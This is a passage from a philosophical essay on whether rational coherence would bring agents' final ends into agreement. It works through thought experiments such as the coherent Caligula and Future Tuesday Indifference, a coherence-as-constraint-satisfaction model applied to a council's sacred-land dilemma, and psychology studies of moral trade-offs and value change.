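Sobel credits Smith with refusing to make agreement true by definition, but Smith came close to doing so in another paper, "Internal Reasons". *Why Prefer a System of Desires* (Hills 2008), a prize-winning student essay, quotes a passage in which Smith writes that rational creatures would desire alike because this is part of "what defines them to be 'rational'". Smith adds that making one's desires coherent partly involves finding a set on which other rational creatures would also converge. On this definition, two thinkers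 who finish with different ends cannot both be fully coherent, however well each one's attitudes fit together. This changes the meaning of "coherence", because whether a person's desires cohere now depends on what goes on in other minds. One mark of a structural failure was that an observer could spot it by looking at one person's attitudes alone, and that would no longer be possible.

Hills also doubts that reason requires people to generalize their desires. Suppose someone likes greyhounds, poodles and Chihuahuas, each for its own sake and for no common reason. She may come to love all dogs, including Scottish terriers, which she has never met, but Hills sees nothing irrational in her stopping at three breeds. Likewise, Europeans who had seen only white swans were not rationally required to conclude that all swans are white. The dog example is a little too easy a case for Hills, since liking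 dogs is close to a matter of taste. It would be harder to excuse a person who cared about the suffering of three nationalities and no others. Still, it is not obvious that her fault would be a failure to make her concerns systematic.

Smith had supported his optimism with history, claiming that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that the arguments behind much of this agreement were often bad and aimed at people in no position to object. They worked because speaker and audience already shared a moral vocabulary, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. Many also relied on religious authority, which Smith expects better reasoners to set aside. History would support Smith only if it included cases where radically different cultures came to agree because the facts and logic were good. Even then, Sobel remarks, agreement among all actual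 people would not be enough, and treating it as enough would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters".

Sobel thinks people could still have reasons to act if ideal agents' desires failed to converge. Smith held in 1994 that arbitrary desires give nobody reasons. On that view, a single ideal agent with unusual desires would leave everybody else without a reason to avoid pain, which Sobel finds hard to take seriously. He has a reason to choose chocolate ice cream because he likes it, though he could have been perfectly rational without liking it. An end can therefore be arbitrary, in the sense that rationality does not require it, and still matter a great deal to the person who has it.

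### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Critics also try to describe particular agents who are coherent but want terrible or absurd things. The best-known example is the coherent Caligula, who aims to maximize suffering in the world and whose possibility Petersen concedes. Gibbard (1999) gave this example in *Morality as consistency in living*. He was answering the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who follows Immanuel Kant in holding that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby committed to morality.

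Caligula need not be ignorant or confused. He can know exactly what suffering is like, choose the most effective means of causing it, and plan years ahead. He even does well on Smith's test of generality, which led Hubin's two people to extend their concern from friends to everyone. If Caligula begins by wanting only his enemies to suffer, the same test leads him to want everyone to suffer. Consistency may require him to welcome his own suffering too. That would make him stranger, but his attitudes still wouldn't conflict.

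One coherent agent like Caligula would be enough to refute the claim that every possible coherent agent converges. A Kantian has to answer by finding a hidden inconsistency in him, not just by describing his wickedness. The example shows that an agent's final ends depend on where the agent starts, but not that two agents who start alike could end up with different ends. It also isn't evidence about what actual people would want after reflection.

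Parfit's example of a man who ignores pain he will feel on a future Tuesday is less sinister. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference. It does not come from any false belief, and it stops whenever a Tuesday arrives.

*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the Humean philosopher Sharon Street, describes this agent in detail and calls her Hortense. As Petersen recounts the story, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Her Tuesday self will try to cancel, so she has to stop herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. But her Tuesday self will remember the whole plan and can prepare against it. Street concludes that Hortense is "a person at war with herself".

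Her story supports Petersen's reply that coherence over time rules such an agent out. But the problem is her switching, and it has little to do with how odd her end is. Someone who wanted to be a surgeon on weekdays and to abolish surgery at weekends would undermine her own efforts in the same way.

In Street's second version, the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent to Tuesday pain when Tuesday comes. He feels the pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might stay calm while walking on hot coals. He never regrets his plans or tries to undo them. Described this way, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

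The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) contains a good objection to Indy. Locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. His detachment comes first and his belief about the day follows from it. So he may just prefer to have pain when it will not make him suffer, which is a sensible preference that happens to pick out Tuesdays. To test him, the post offers a choice between two experiences:

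- intense suffering on Tuesday, with his mind altered so that he believes it is Wednesday and cannot detach himself
- moderate suffering on Wednesday

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable. The post concludes that real Future Tuesday Indifference, which is about the day itself, seems as irrational as ever.

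That may well be right, but if the agent is irrational, his failure is substantive, because he fails to care about something worth caring about. An agent who attaches his indifference to the day as such can have the same preferences all week, take the means to his ends, and stand by his choices whenever he knows the facts, so no two of his attitudes clash. The objection spoils Street's attempt to make the agent sympathetic, but it doesn't show that a coherent agent can't have a mad end.

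A defender could reply, with Smith, that coherence also forbids arbitrary distinctions, such as the one between Tuesday and Wednesday. In a 2009 article about Parfit's man, which Petersen quotes, Smith concluded that there is no clear line between theories with merely procedural principles of rationality and theories that add substantive ones. This broader notion of coherence would condemn the man who ignores Tuesdays, but a defender who uses it must admit that it may be partly a view about what is worth caring about. It also would not condemn Caligula, because his end does not mention any particular day, place or person.

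Street uses such agents to argue against people who believe in truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Her eccentrics also include one who counts blades of grass and one who clasps his hands. In a passage quoted in *moral lottery* (2011), she argues that if such truths exist, we are probably among the unlucky who, like the coherent eccentrics, are "hopeless at recognizing" them. The post replies that this treats rival systems of value like tickets in a fair lottery, each about equally likely to win, and questions giving them equal odds. The reply seems sound as a defence of our confidence in our own values. But a coherent Caligula could also refuse to give our values equal odds with his, so the reply gives him no reason to change his mind.

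### Wanting whatever happens

The fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach ends a conflict by changing his desires instead of the world. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about well-being, describes an extreme version of this method, in which an imaginary machine performs minor neurosurgery that makes a person desire everything that actually happens. She is never frustrated again, but she has no motive to act and sinks into lethargy, even though her new desires may be in perfect reflective equilibrium.

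The paper considers how a defender of coherence might object to this treatment. Plausible rules of coherence include not desiring both a thing and its opposite, not desiring what one knows to be impossible, and wanting the means to one's ends. The defender can say that a rational change of desire starts from a person's present desires and makes them somewhat more coherent. On this view, entering the machine changes her desires abruptly, and the new ones are not a coherent extension of her old ones.

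This reply depends on the size of the leap, so it also rules out large changes that nobody objects to. An adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of the desires she had at five, yet she has done nothing wrong by growing up. The reply also doesn't address someone who reaches the same state gradually. One of the rules was not to desire what one knows to be impossible. A person who followed it each time she learned that something she wanted was impossible would give up one desire after another, and each change would remove a real conflict. If the Lakota became certain that Congress would never return the Black Hills, the rule would require them to stop wanting the hills back. Many people would call that resignation rather than better reasoning.

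Other judgements in the paper suggest that coherence is too easy to achieve. Someone with no desires has a perfectly coherent set, and Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fits well with his other desires. The proposed remedy is that desires can be fitting or unfitting, as beliefs can be true or false, so that wanting every injustice that occurs is a mistake. This answers the machine case, but it relies on a standard for desires that does not come from coherence.

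### Coherence as a total score

The philosopher Paul Thagard and the computer scientist Karsten Verbeurgt turned coherence into an exact mathematical problem in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1997). Their model suits this dispute because Petersen, on the convergence side, cites it when he describes the balancing of competing goals, although he now leans toward a different formal account. In the model, a mind contains elements such as beliefs, goals and possible actions. Pairs of elements that support each other have a positive link, and pairs that conflict have a negative link. Each link has a weight *w* that measures its strength.

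The agent sorts the elements into a set A that it accepts and a set R that it rejects. It satisfies a positive link by treating the two elements alike, accepting both or rejecting both. It satisfies a negative link by accepting one element and rejecting the other. The coherence of the result is the total weight of the satisfied links:

W(A, R) = Σ w(positive links within A or within R) + Σ w(negative links between A and R)

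The most coherent arrangement is the one with the largest W. It need not satisfy every link, because sometimes no arrangement can.

Imagine a council that has received an offer of money for sacred land. Four elements are in play:

- S: the land may not be sold.
- M: take the money and build a clinic.
- D1: this is a sale.
- D2: this is care for our children.

The prohibition (S) and taking the money (M) conflict strongly, so the link between them has a weight of −3. Describing the deal as a sale (D1) supports the prohibition, so S–D1 is +2. Describing it as care for children (D2) supports taking the money, so M–D2 is also +2. The two descriptions conflict, so D1–D2 is −2.

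Suppose the council accepts S and D1 and rejects M and D2. It then satisfies all four links and scores 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 9. A council that accepts M and D2 and rejects S and D1 also satisfies all four links and scores 9. One council keeps the land and the other sells it, but the model ranks them equally.

This does not depend on the numbers. Whether an agent satisfies a link depends only on whether it treats the two elements alike or differently. If it swaps the sets, accepting everything it rejected and rejecting everything it accepted, it still treats the same pairs of elements alike. It therefore satisfies the same links as before, so W(A, R) = W(R, A) for every arrangement. No arrangement can be the single most coherent one, and something other than coherence must break the tie.

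Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025) point out in *Chapter 6 - Coherence*, part of an online textbook, that a person who reversed every belief, so that she thought the Moon was made of cheese and Amsterdam was not the capital of the Netherlands, would be exactly as coherent as before. No philosopher who argues for convergence holds that bare coherence is enough. Smith requires ideal reasoners to have true beliefs, and Petersen requires some starting goals. The result is useful because it makes everyone say where the guidance beyond coherence comes from.

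### Inputs and routes

A bonus for accepting certain elements can break the tie. Suppose the council gets 1 extra point for accepting S, because its members feel the prohibition strongly, and 2 extra points for accepting D2, because the clinic's benefits are vivid to them. Keeping the land now scores 10 and taking the money scores 11.

There is now a single best arrangement, but a council that starts by keeping the land may never find it. Suppose it reconsiders one element at a time and makes a change only if the change raises the total. These are its options:

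| Change | Accepted afterwards | Links satisfied | Score with bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S, D1 | all four | 10 |
| Drop S | D1 | M–D2, D1–D2 | 4 |
| Add M | S, M, D1 | S–D1, D1–D2 | 5 |
| Drop D1 | S | S–M, M–D2 | 6 |
| Add D2 | S, D1, D2 | S–M, S–D1 | 8 |
| All four at once | M, D2 | all four | 11 |

Changing any one element lowers the council's coherence, and changing two or three together does not raise it, so the council stays at 10. To reach 11, it has to reverse its position on every element at once or accept lower coherence along the way.

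The order in which undecided agents consider the elements can have the same effect. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a simple procedure that takes the elements one by one and accepts or rejects each, whichever adds more weight given the elements already placed. If a council adds the bonuses to this procedure and takes the elements in the order S, M, D1, D2, it accepts S for its bonus, rejects M because of S, accepts D1, and rejects D2, for a total of 10. A second council with the same elements, links and bonuses takes them in the order D2, M, S, D1. It accepts D2 for its bonus, accepts M because of D2, and then rejects both S and D1, for a total of 11.

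Thagard and Verbeurgt do not recommend this procedure, because it depends so heavily on the order. They suggest it may still describe people to some extent, since limits of memory and attention could make people settle for whatever looks best locally. They call for experiments, and psychologists have since studied how judgements shift towards coherence while people decide.

The first of the example's two lessons is that the best outcome depends on the inputs. If the bonuses are swapped, so that S gets 2 and D2 gets 1, keeping the land wins by 11 to 10. Two agents with different bonuses can therefore each find the most coherent arrangement available to them and still disagree, without either making an error in reasoning. Caligula illustrates this, as does Kelly and McGrath's objection that reflective equilibrium is only as good as the judgements it starts from.

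The second lesson is that an agent's route can keep it from the best outcome even when the inputs are fixed. The argument from human psychology needs this kind of dependence, but the council stuck at 10 does not show that ideal agents have it. Four elements allow only sixteen arrangements. An agent that compared them all would choose 11 wherever it started, and a defender of convergence can say that an ideal agent would do this.

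Without the bonuses, however, two of the sixteen arrangements tie with a score of 9, and an agent that compared them all would have no reason of coherence to prefer either. If it had to choose, even an ideal agent's choice would depend on its starting point, the order of its thoughts or a coin toss. This is a small example of Hubin's underdetermination, in which one set of attitudes has two admissible successors.

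Much also depends on how ideal an agent has to be. With 100 elements there are more than 10³⁰ arrangements to compare, and Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that the general problem is NP-hard. No efficient method can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. One method they describe guarantees at least 87.8 percent of the best possible score, but Blokpoel and van Rooij point out that an arrangement with nearly the best score can differ from the best one to any degree. For example, the council's two positions disagree on every element, although the lower score, 10, is about 91 percent of the higher, 11. Unless its powers were unlimited, even a vastly powerful reasoner might therefore come very close to full coherence and still have ends that depended on its route.

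### Which inputs deserve priority

Defenders of convergence can accept the first lesson and deny that all inputs are equal. Thagard and Verbeurgt do something similar for beliefs. They call a problem *pure* when it favours no elements, *foundational* when the agent must accept certain favoured elements, and *discriminating* when favoured elements get a bonus but the agent may still reject them if they fit badly with everything else. The working computer models of coherence have all been discriminating. They give the bonus to the results of observation and experiment, on the grounds that the world helps to cause these, so a sane person's beliefs and their exact reversal are not equally acceptable.

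*Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) describes giving priority to data as the most common approach. It also mentions that, when there is nothing else to go on, one can accept whichever of the two sets has more internal coherence relative to its size. This would not help the council, because S and D1 have one link of +2 between them, and so do M and D2.

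Observation does not settle the council's choice either. Suppose the contract transfers ownership of the land, so the deal is a sale, and suppose the clinic would treat the community's children. Both descriptions are then true, so a council that respects the facts must accept both D1 and D2. Without bonuses, accepting S and rejecting M now satisfies S–M and S–D1 and scores 5. Accepting M and rejecting S satisfies S–M and M–D2 and also scores 5, so the two choices are still tied.

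Restoring the original bonuses breaks the tie and changes the answer. The council now accepts D2 either way, so the bonus for D2 no longer favours the money, and keeping the land wins by 8 to 7. Facing the facts removed an advantage that the money got from a one-sided description. But the extra point for S decides the result, and S is a value. Those who argue for convergence need a reason to think the council was entitled to that point.

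Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge that the problem is harder in ethics than in science. They do not think it obvious how coherence could justify, for example, the judgement that people may eat some animals but not other people. They suggest that ethical judgements are partly tied to factual ones, so some of the objectivity of observation may carry over. In some cases it surely does. If an elder opposes a sale because she believes the buyer will dynamite a burial ground, evidence about the buyer's plans bears on her opposition. Such evidence matters less if she thinks the land should not be sold to anybody.

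*The Desire Machine* raises a more general version of the worry. Observation keeps supplying new information from outside a person's system of beliefs, but it is unclear what could do the same for her desires. The paper discusses one candidate, the philosopher Dale Dorsey's proposal to give weight to people's judgements about a life they have actually lived. This has some appeal for sacred values, since people who have lived with a sacred place presumably know something about its worth that a visitor does not. But someone who had been through the desire machine would also rate her life as excellent. And each person has only one life to judge, so those who kept the land and those who sold it could each report how their own choice had turned out, but nobody could compare the two from experience.

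## The case that people resolve value conflicts in answer to reasons

The imaginary council could not choose between its land and a clinic until somebody gave extra weight to one of them. Real people usually do choose. Some psychologists think people weigh conflicting values in a steady way, rather than inventing the weights afterwards to suit whatever they did. On this view, people who discover an inconsistency tend to revise the attitude they have more reason to give up.

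If people resolve value conflicts in answer to reasons, chance differences in how they arrive at their values should matter less than the argument from human psychology supposes. But this would not be enough for their values to converge, because different people might consistently give the same considerations different weights.

### A war with middle options

Most experiments on moral conflict use some version of the trolley problem, in which a person must either kill one bystander or let five workers die, with no option in between. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) wrote a dilemma that allows compromises.

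Country A is certain to win a long war against country B, whose rulers started it against the will of their civilians. If A fights only on the battlefield, millions of soldiers will die, about half from each side and nearly all of them conscripts. If A bombs B's cities, civilians will die, but B will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will be lost. A can also do some of each. In one scenario there are 6 million soldiers at risk, and A could save them all by killing 4 million civilians. Participants chose from five outcomes:

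| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million |
| 1 million | 5 million |
| 2 million | 3 million |
| 3 million | 2 million |
| 4 million | 0 |

In the 21 such scenarios, the number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes, for comparison with older experiments. The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online and asked them for the answer that *felt* morally right. Everyone went through all 21 scenarios twice, once as described above and once with a change in who had consented to the war. In the changed version, the soldiers were volunteers for 900 participants, and the civilians had supported the war for the other 845.

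Seventy-one percent of participants chose a middle option in at least one of their two rounds. Few of these choices can have been mistakes, since people who compromised at all did so in 58 percent of the scenarios that allowed it. Participants also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death would save more of them. Consent mattered too, as expected. In every scenario, participants on average saved the most soldiers when the civilians had backed the war and the fewest when the soldiers had volunteered.

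Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. Write *c* for civilians spared, *s* for soldiers saved and α for the weight on civilians. A further number measures how strongly people respond to the exchange rate between the two kinds of lives, and it came out close to 2 each time, which simplifies the formula to roughly

v(c, s) = √(α·c) + √((1 − α)·s)

The best option is the one with the highest v. Because of the square roots, each extra life saved in a group adds less than the one before, so a mixture often has a higher v than either extreme. The weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. With a weight of 0.61, the best option is to save about half the soldiers when each civilian death saves 1.5 of them, and about two thirds when it saves 3.

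### Testing consistency with two choices

Average answers can look consistent even when individuals' answers are not, so the researchers also checked each person's answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Economists use this axiom to test whether a shopper's purchases could all come from a single ranking of goods. When someone picks x although y was available, she reveals that she ranks x at least as high as y. If y was plainly better than z, she also reveals that she ranks x above z. She violates the axiom if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she ranks x at least as high as y and also ranks y above x.

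This example uses two of the 21 scenarios, and the choices are invented. The figures are millions of civilians spared, then millions of soldiers saved.

| | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| First war | (2, 0), (1, 3), (0, 6) | (2, 0) |
| Second war | (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 2), (1, 3), (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

In the first war she turned down (0, 6), which is better than (0, 5) because it saves another million soldiers with no more civilian deaths. She therefore ranks (2, 0) above (0, 5). In the second war she turned down (2, 2), which is better than (2, 0) for the same reason, so she ranks (0, 5) above (2, 0), and no single ranking allows both. Her choices look odd even without the axiom, because she refuses to bomb anyone when each civilian death would save three soldiers, then bombs as heavily as possible when each death would save only 1.25.

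With 21 scenarios, a person can commit up to 152 violations. Simulated agents that answered at random had a median of 61. A second set of agents, which responded to the exchange rate as participants did on average but had no ranking behind their answers, had a median of 45. The median for real participants was zero. In the version where neither group was willing, 71 percent committed no violations. Among those who compromised, the figure was 59 percent, which is more impressive because someone who gives the same extreme answer every time can't violate the axiom.

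The test needs some assumptions, because a person who thought all outcomes equally right could choose anything without contradicting herself. The researchers assume, among other things, that people think it better to save more of one group if the other group loses nothing, which seems safe enough here.

Passing the test shows only structural rationality. Someone who gave civilians no weight would pass perfectly, and so would someone who cared only about civilians. Participants also never had to give up an attitude, because the experiment presented them with a conflict between values and did not point out any inconsistency. The experiment supports the view that people can balance things they care about, but it does not show how they revise what they care about. It also tested a tragic trade-off, in which lives are weighed against other lives, whereas people often refuse outright to weigh lives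 against money.

### Greene's objection

The experiment was partly a response to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional reaction against harming the bystander and slower reasoning about how many lives would be saved. In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that people experience the emotional reaction as an absolute demand, which they can obey or override but cannot compromise on. They called this idea speculative and asked for a test. Guzmán and colleagues took the many compromises in the experiment as a refutation.

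Greene replied in *The dual-process theory of moral judgment* (2023) that his theory allows for compromises. He also held that it can accommodate people's responses to the number of lives at stake, citing his earlier work with Amitai Shenhav, *Integrative moral judgment* (2014).

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that Greene had not addressed their central finding. They argue that his theory has to explain compromises that also fit a single ranking, and their simulated agents showed that responding to the number of lives does not guarantee this. They add that the 2014 model combines emotional aversion with a utilitarian assessment but gives no way to work out how many civilians should die.

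They are right that such a loose theory would fit almost any result, but they go too far in claiming that *no* version of dual-process theory could explain the data. If the mind combined emotion and calculation into one score for each option and chose the option with the highest score, its choices would satisfy the axiom. Such a theory would closely resemble their own. Greene has changed his position a little. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), he writes that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision", though he still cites studies of brain damage as evidence for two distinct processes.

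Guzmán and colleagues also argue that conscious reasoning could not have produced consistent compromises, since a person would have to keep track of as many as 435 comparisons. This seems too strong as well, because a person who reasons from an explicit principle can be consistent without tracking them. Suppose someone multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved and takes the option with the largest product, sparing the civilians whenever there is no middle option. In the two wars above she would choose (1, 3) and (2, 2). She would compromise wherever she could, with few or no violations, and would not need to remember her earlier answers. Most participants probably did something else, because this rule always picks an option near the middle, while participants' choices as a group shifted with the exchange rate.

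Whether Greene or the rival theory is right matters little to the dispute about final ends. Greene told Harvard Magazine that "reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals", although it can check whether two things are consistent. That is close to Hume's position. The rival theory doesn't contradict this position, since the theory describes a mind that consistently applies whatever weights it has.

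### Consistent people who disagree

The weights differed a great deal from person to person. Guzmán and colleagues sorted participants by their answers in each version of the war, with these results in percent:

| | Soldiers volunteered | Neither group willing | Civilians supported the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 47 | 64 | 57 |
| Always spared every civilian | 36 | 14 | 9 |
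| Always saved every soldier | 10 | 17 | 29 |
| Switched between the extremes | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The middle column contains two groups of similar size who disagree as much as the dilemma allows. In the scenario with 6 million soldiers, one group would kill 4 million civilians and the other would kill none. Both groups are consistent in all 21 scenarios, so the axiom gives neither a reason to change its answers, however many times they repeat the exercise.

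The table also shows that people treated consent as relevant and mostly agreed about which way it should shift the answer. Between the two rounds, 69 percent of participants never moved against the expected direction in any scenario, compared with fewer than 1 percent of simulated agents. This resembles the thin agreement that Sobel thought likely, because participants largely agreed on what counts and in which direction, but not on how much it counts. Smith's two universal desires also leave open how much each consideration counts.

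Cosmides, Guzman and Tooby think that every human mind has the same system for moral trade-offs and that each person's experience calibrates it. In *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (2019), they predict that moral intuitions will vary across people, cultures and situations. They suggest that this variation may follow patterns, much as Earth and Neptune have different orbits under one law of gravitation. A defender of convergence could argue that people calibrated by different experiences might move closer to agreement if each could learn what the others have learned. But the analogy also fits the opposite view, because a common law does not bring the two planets into the same orbit.

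### Students who ranked freedom above equality

In 1966, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach, at Michigan State University, began trying to make people aware of inconsistencies they already had, to see what they would do about them. Other researchers had created conflicts by getting people to act against their attitudes, or by telling them that people they respected disagreed with them. Rokeach studied what he called terminal values, beliefs about which end states of existence are desirable. These are close to final ends, though someone might value freedom, for example, partly for what it makes possible.

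McLellan's thesis *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change* (1974), written under Rokeach's guidance, describes the main experiment. Students ranked 18 terminal values and guessed how their fellow students would rank them. They then saw the actual average rankings, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that Michigan State students were apparently "much more interested in their own freedom" than in other people's.

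Next the students stated their position on civil rights and saw a second set of figures, which showed that opponents of civil rights had ranked freedom very high and equality very low, while active supporters had ranked equality above freedom. The experimenter suggested that the opponents might care a great deal about their own freedom and be indifferent to other people's. The students compared all this with their own rankings and marked the ones they were dissatisfied with. A control group only ranked the values.

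Rokeach tested everyone again after three weeks, after three to five months and after 15 to 17 months. Freedom and equality had generally both risen in the experimental group's rankings, and neither had risen in the control group's. At the two later tests, the experimental group's racial attitudes had also become more egalitarian than the control group's. Up to 21 months after the session, members of the experimental group were more likely than the control group to take actions such as joining the NAACP, the civil rights organization. These effects lasted a long time for a single session, and the behaviour in particular is hard to explain as students writing what the experimenter wanted to read.

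Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube later tried the method on television and reported the results in *The Great American Values Test* (1984). They broadcast a half-hour programme in one part of Washington state and used a city that did not receive it as a comparison. Over the following months, people who had watched it without interruption gave more money than non-viewers to causes connected with the values it discussed. Donations are a good measure because they cost the giver money. But people chose whether to watch to the end, and those who did may have been more sympathetic from the start.

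### Why equality went up

A student who had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh could also have restored consistency by lowering freedom to match, giving up her sympathy for civil rights, or deciding that she was not especially egalitarian. Rokeach argued that people revise whatever conflicts with their self-image. The students saw themselves as fair-minded and democratic, so they changed the ranking.

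Grube (1976) tested this directly in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*. He divided students who had ranked equality between 13th and 18th by whether this low ranking seemed to conflict with how they saw themselves. Both groups then went through a session designed to raise equality's ranking. Five weeks later, it had risen significantly only among the students whose low ranking had seemed to conflict with their view of themselves.

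Students whose disregard for equality fitted their self-image had no inconsistency to resolve, and they did not significantly change. This is good evidence that the sessions did more than press students to agree. It also counts against the hope that coherence will bring people together. The same session could leave these students and those who did change further apart than before, as Hume's followers would expect.

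Rokeach, in a passage McLellan quotes, writes that "society and its agents have the most say" in how people conceive of themselves. McLellan concludes that an experimenter can probably shift people's values only in directions that their upbringing supports. American students in the late 1960s had learned to think of themselves as egalitarian. If students elsewhere had learned to think of themselves as loyal subjects of a king, the same method might have led them to rank obedience higher.

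The feedback favoured equality too, because the experimenter described one pattern of rankings as apparently selfish and made no similar comment about the other. An experimenter could instead suggest that people who put equality first do not much mind who runs their lives. McLellan would expect that comment to fail with these students, but the main experiment did not test it, so its results cannot separate the influence of the students' own values from that of the feedback.

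McLellan's own experiment shows how much the presentation mattered. He gave 300 students different combinations of three kinds of information: their own rankings, other students' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. Versions without the other students' rankings, or without the interpretation, did not significantly change how students ranked freedom or equality. He thinks the other students' rankings help people see what the survey's vague labels mean, and the interpretation keeps them from ignoring the conflict. A sceptic would say the students needed to be told what to conclude.

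Both could be partly right. Simple conformity is a poor explanation, because the average student ranked equality only eleventh, and copying the average would not have raised its rank very far. *The dual route to value change*, a review of how values shift, lists consistency as one of five influences, alongside priming, adaptation, identification with others and direct persuasion. Rokeach's session probably combined at least three of them.

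Another result in the thesis supports convergence more directly. McLellan interviewed the students using Lawrence Kohlberg's test, which sorts people into levels by how they reason about moral problems. Students at higher levels ranked values more similarly, and those at the highest level had the most stable rankings. This is roughly what one would see if better reasoning brings values closer together. But the students all attended one university, and Kohlberg's higher levels favour appeals to general principles of justice, so the test may have picked out people who already shared an outlook.

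### Counterexamples and like cases

An experimenter told Rokeach's students what their inconsistency meant. In *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (2015), by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, participants were left to work out more for themselves. They strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives, then considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority of people think following the principle would be wrong. Afterwards they endorsed the principle less strongly, and the change lasted at least several hours.

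The participants could have kept the principle and changed their minds about the case, as some utilitarian philosophers do. Presumably they were surer of the case, and if so they did what reflective equilibrium recommends, which looks like good reasoning rather than rationalization. But the researchers had chosen a case about which nearly everyone is sure, and that choice favoured revising the principle, even with no commentary. A case in which following the principle seems obviously right would have given participants no reason to doubt it, and might have made them more confident in it. The participants were also revising a moral belief, so the experiment does not establish that anything they wanted for its own sake had changed.

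In *Moral Reasoning on the Ground* (2012), the philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar describe a more everyday version of the process, which they call consistency reasoning. A person notices, often because somebody else points it out, that she has judged two cases differently although she can find no moral difference between them. For example, a mine owner who would never dig up the town cemetery might see no objection to digging up a Lakota burial ground. If a neighbour asks him what the difference is, he may find one, extend his respect for the cemetery to the burial ground, or conclude that the cemetery was never worth protecting.

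On Campbell and Kumar's account, people resolve such conflicts through both emotion and reasoning. The mine owner reacts strongly to imagining bulldozers among his grandparents' graves, and by comparing the two cases he comes to react similarly to the Lakota site. This helps explain why people so often extend their concern to more cases instead of withdrawing it. It also means that whether they extend or withdraw it depends on which reaction is stronger. Someone raised to feel contempt for the Lakota might find the comparison insulting and look for a difference between the two places.

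Hubin's two people, who came to want strangers as well as friends to flourish, went through something like this, but they may not have had to. Hills would say that the mine owner can care about one graveyard and not another without any structural fault, and consistency reasoning starts only when a person already feels that like cases deserve like treatment. Most people seem to feel this, at least once someone has raised the question, which is a reason to expect some convergence among humans. But a being without the feeling could ignore the neighbour's question.

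### Learning from one's own behaviour

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), Cushman accepts that people make up their reasons after acting, but argues that this can be useful. Along with reasoning, habits, instincts and social norms guide behaviour, and they may contain information that a person has never put into words. By asking what would have made sense of her act, she can make some of that information available to her reasoning.

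Suppose a man never digs near a certain spring, because nobody in his village does. When a visitor asks why, he answers that digging would foul the water, and from then on he believes it. That was never his motive, but if the custom survived because villages that dug near their springs fell ill, the reason he invented is true, and he can apply it to a spring in another valley. In that case he has learned something from his own behaviour, even though he is wrong about why he behaved that way.

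Cushman's defence of rationalization is only as strong as whatever produced the behaviour. The man who takes the money and then decides that the hills were never sacred can also learn from his choice, perhaps that he needed the money more than he had admitted, but his need is not evidence about the hills. Two people from villages with different customs may rationalize equally well and adopt different ends. Cushman shows that changing one's attitudes to fit one's actions is not always a mistake. His argument does not depend on everyone reaching the same ends, and it gives no reason to expect that they will.

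### Agreement without shared ends

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, propose that much moral thinking approximates a negotiation. On their view, people would ideally settle a conflict by finding terms that everyone affected would accept after rational bargaining. People rarely have time for that, so they rely on standing rules instead of negotiating each case, and they imagine what the others would say instead of asking them. When circumstances change, or someone thinks of a better arrangement, people revise the rules much as they would renegotiate a contract.

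The theory borrows its basic model from the mathematician John Nash. Two bargainers measure their gains from each possible deal against what they would have if talks failed, and Nash's solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to the other. Giving all ten to the second person creates the most value, $20, but the first would never agree to it. An even split gives them $5 and $10, and no other split has a larger product. Levine and colleagues also report experiments in which people who divide resources together reach roughly this kind of deal and consider it fair.

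The rule for the war dilemma multiplies the number of civilians spared by the number of soldiers saved, which amounts to treating the two groups as bargainers who each get nothing if talks fail. People's average answers differed from that rule, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers as the exchange rate improved. This is compatible with the theory, since Levine and colleagues do not claim that Nash's formula fits every case or that bargaining explains all of morality.

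If the proposal is right, people who change a moral rule often do so for a reason, which is that the old terms no longer suit everyone. They can also agree on new terms without wanting the same things. Levine and colleagues assume that people have different interests and therefore have something to bargain about. A Lakota family who want to pray at a holy site and a rancher who wants to graze cattle might agree on a right of way to the site without their final ends becoming any more alike.

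Nash's solution also gives less to whoever would suffer more if talks failed. Applied to the Black Hills, it would favour the federal government over the far poorer tribes. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that many people think those with little or no bargaining power still have basic rights, a conviction that must come from somewhere other than the bargain. The model also requires both sides to negotiate, and people who hold something sacred may regard the offer itself as an insult.

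## How people respond when a sacred value is given a price

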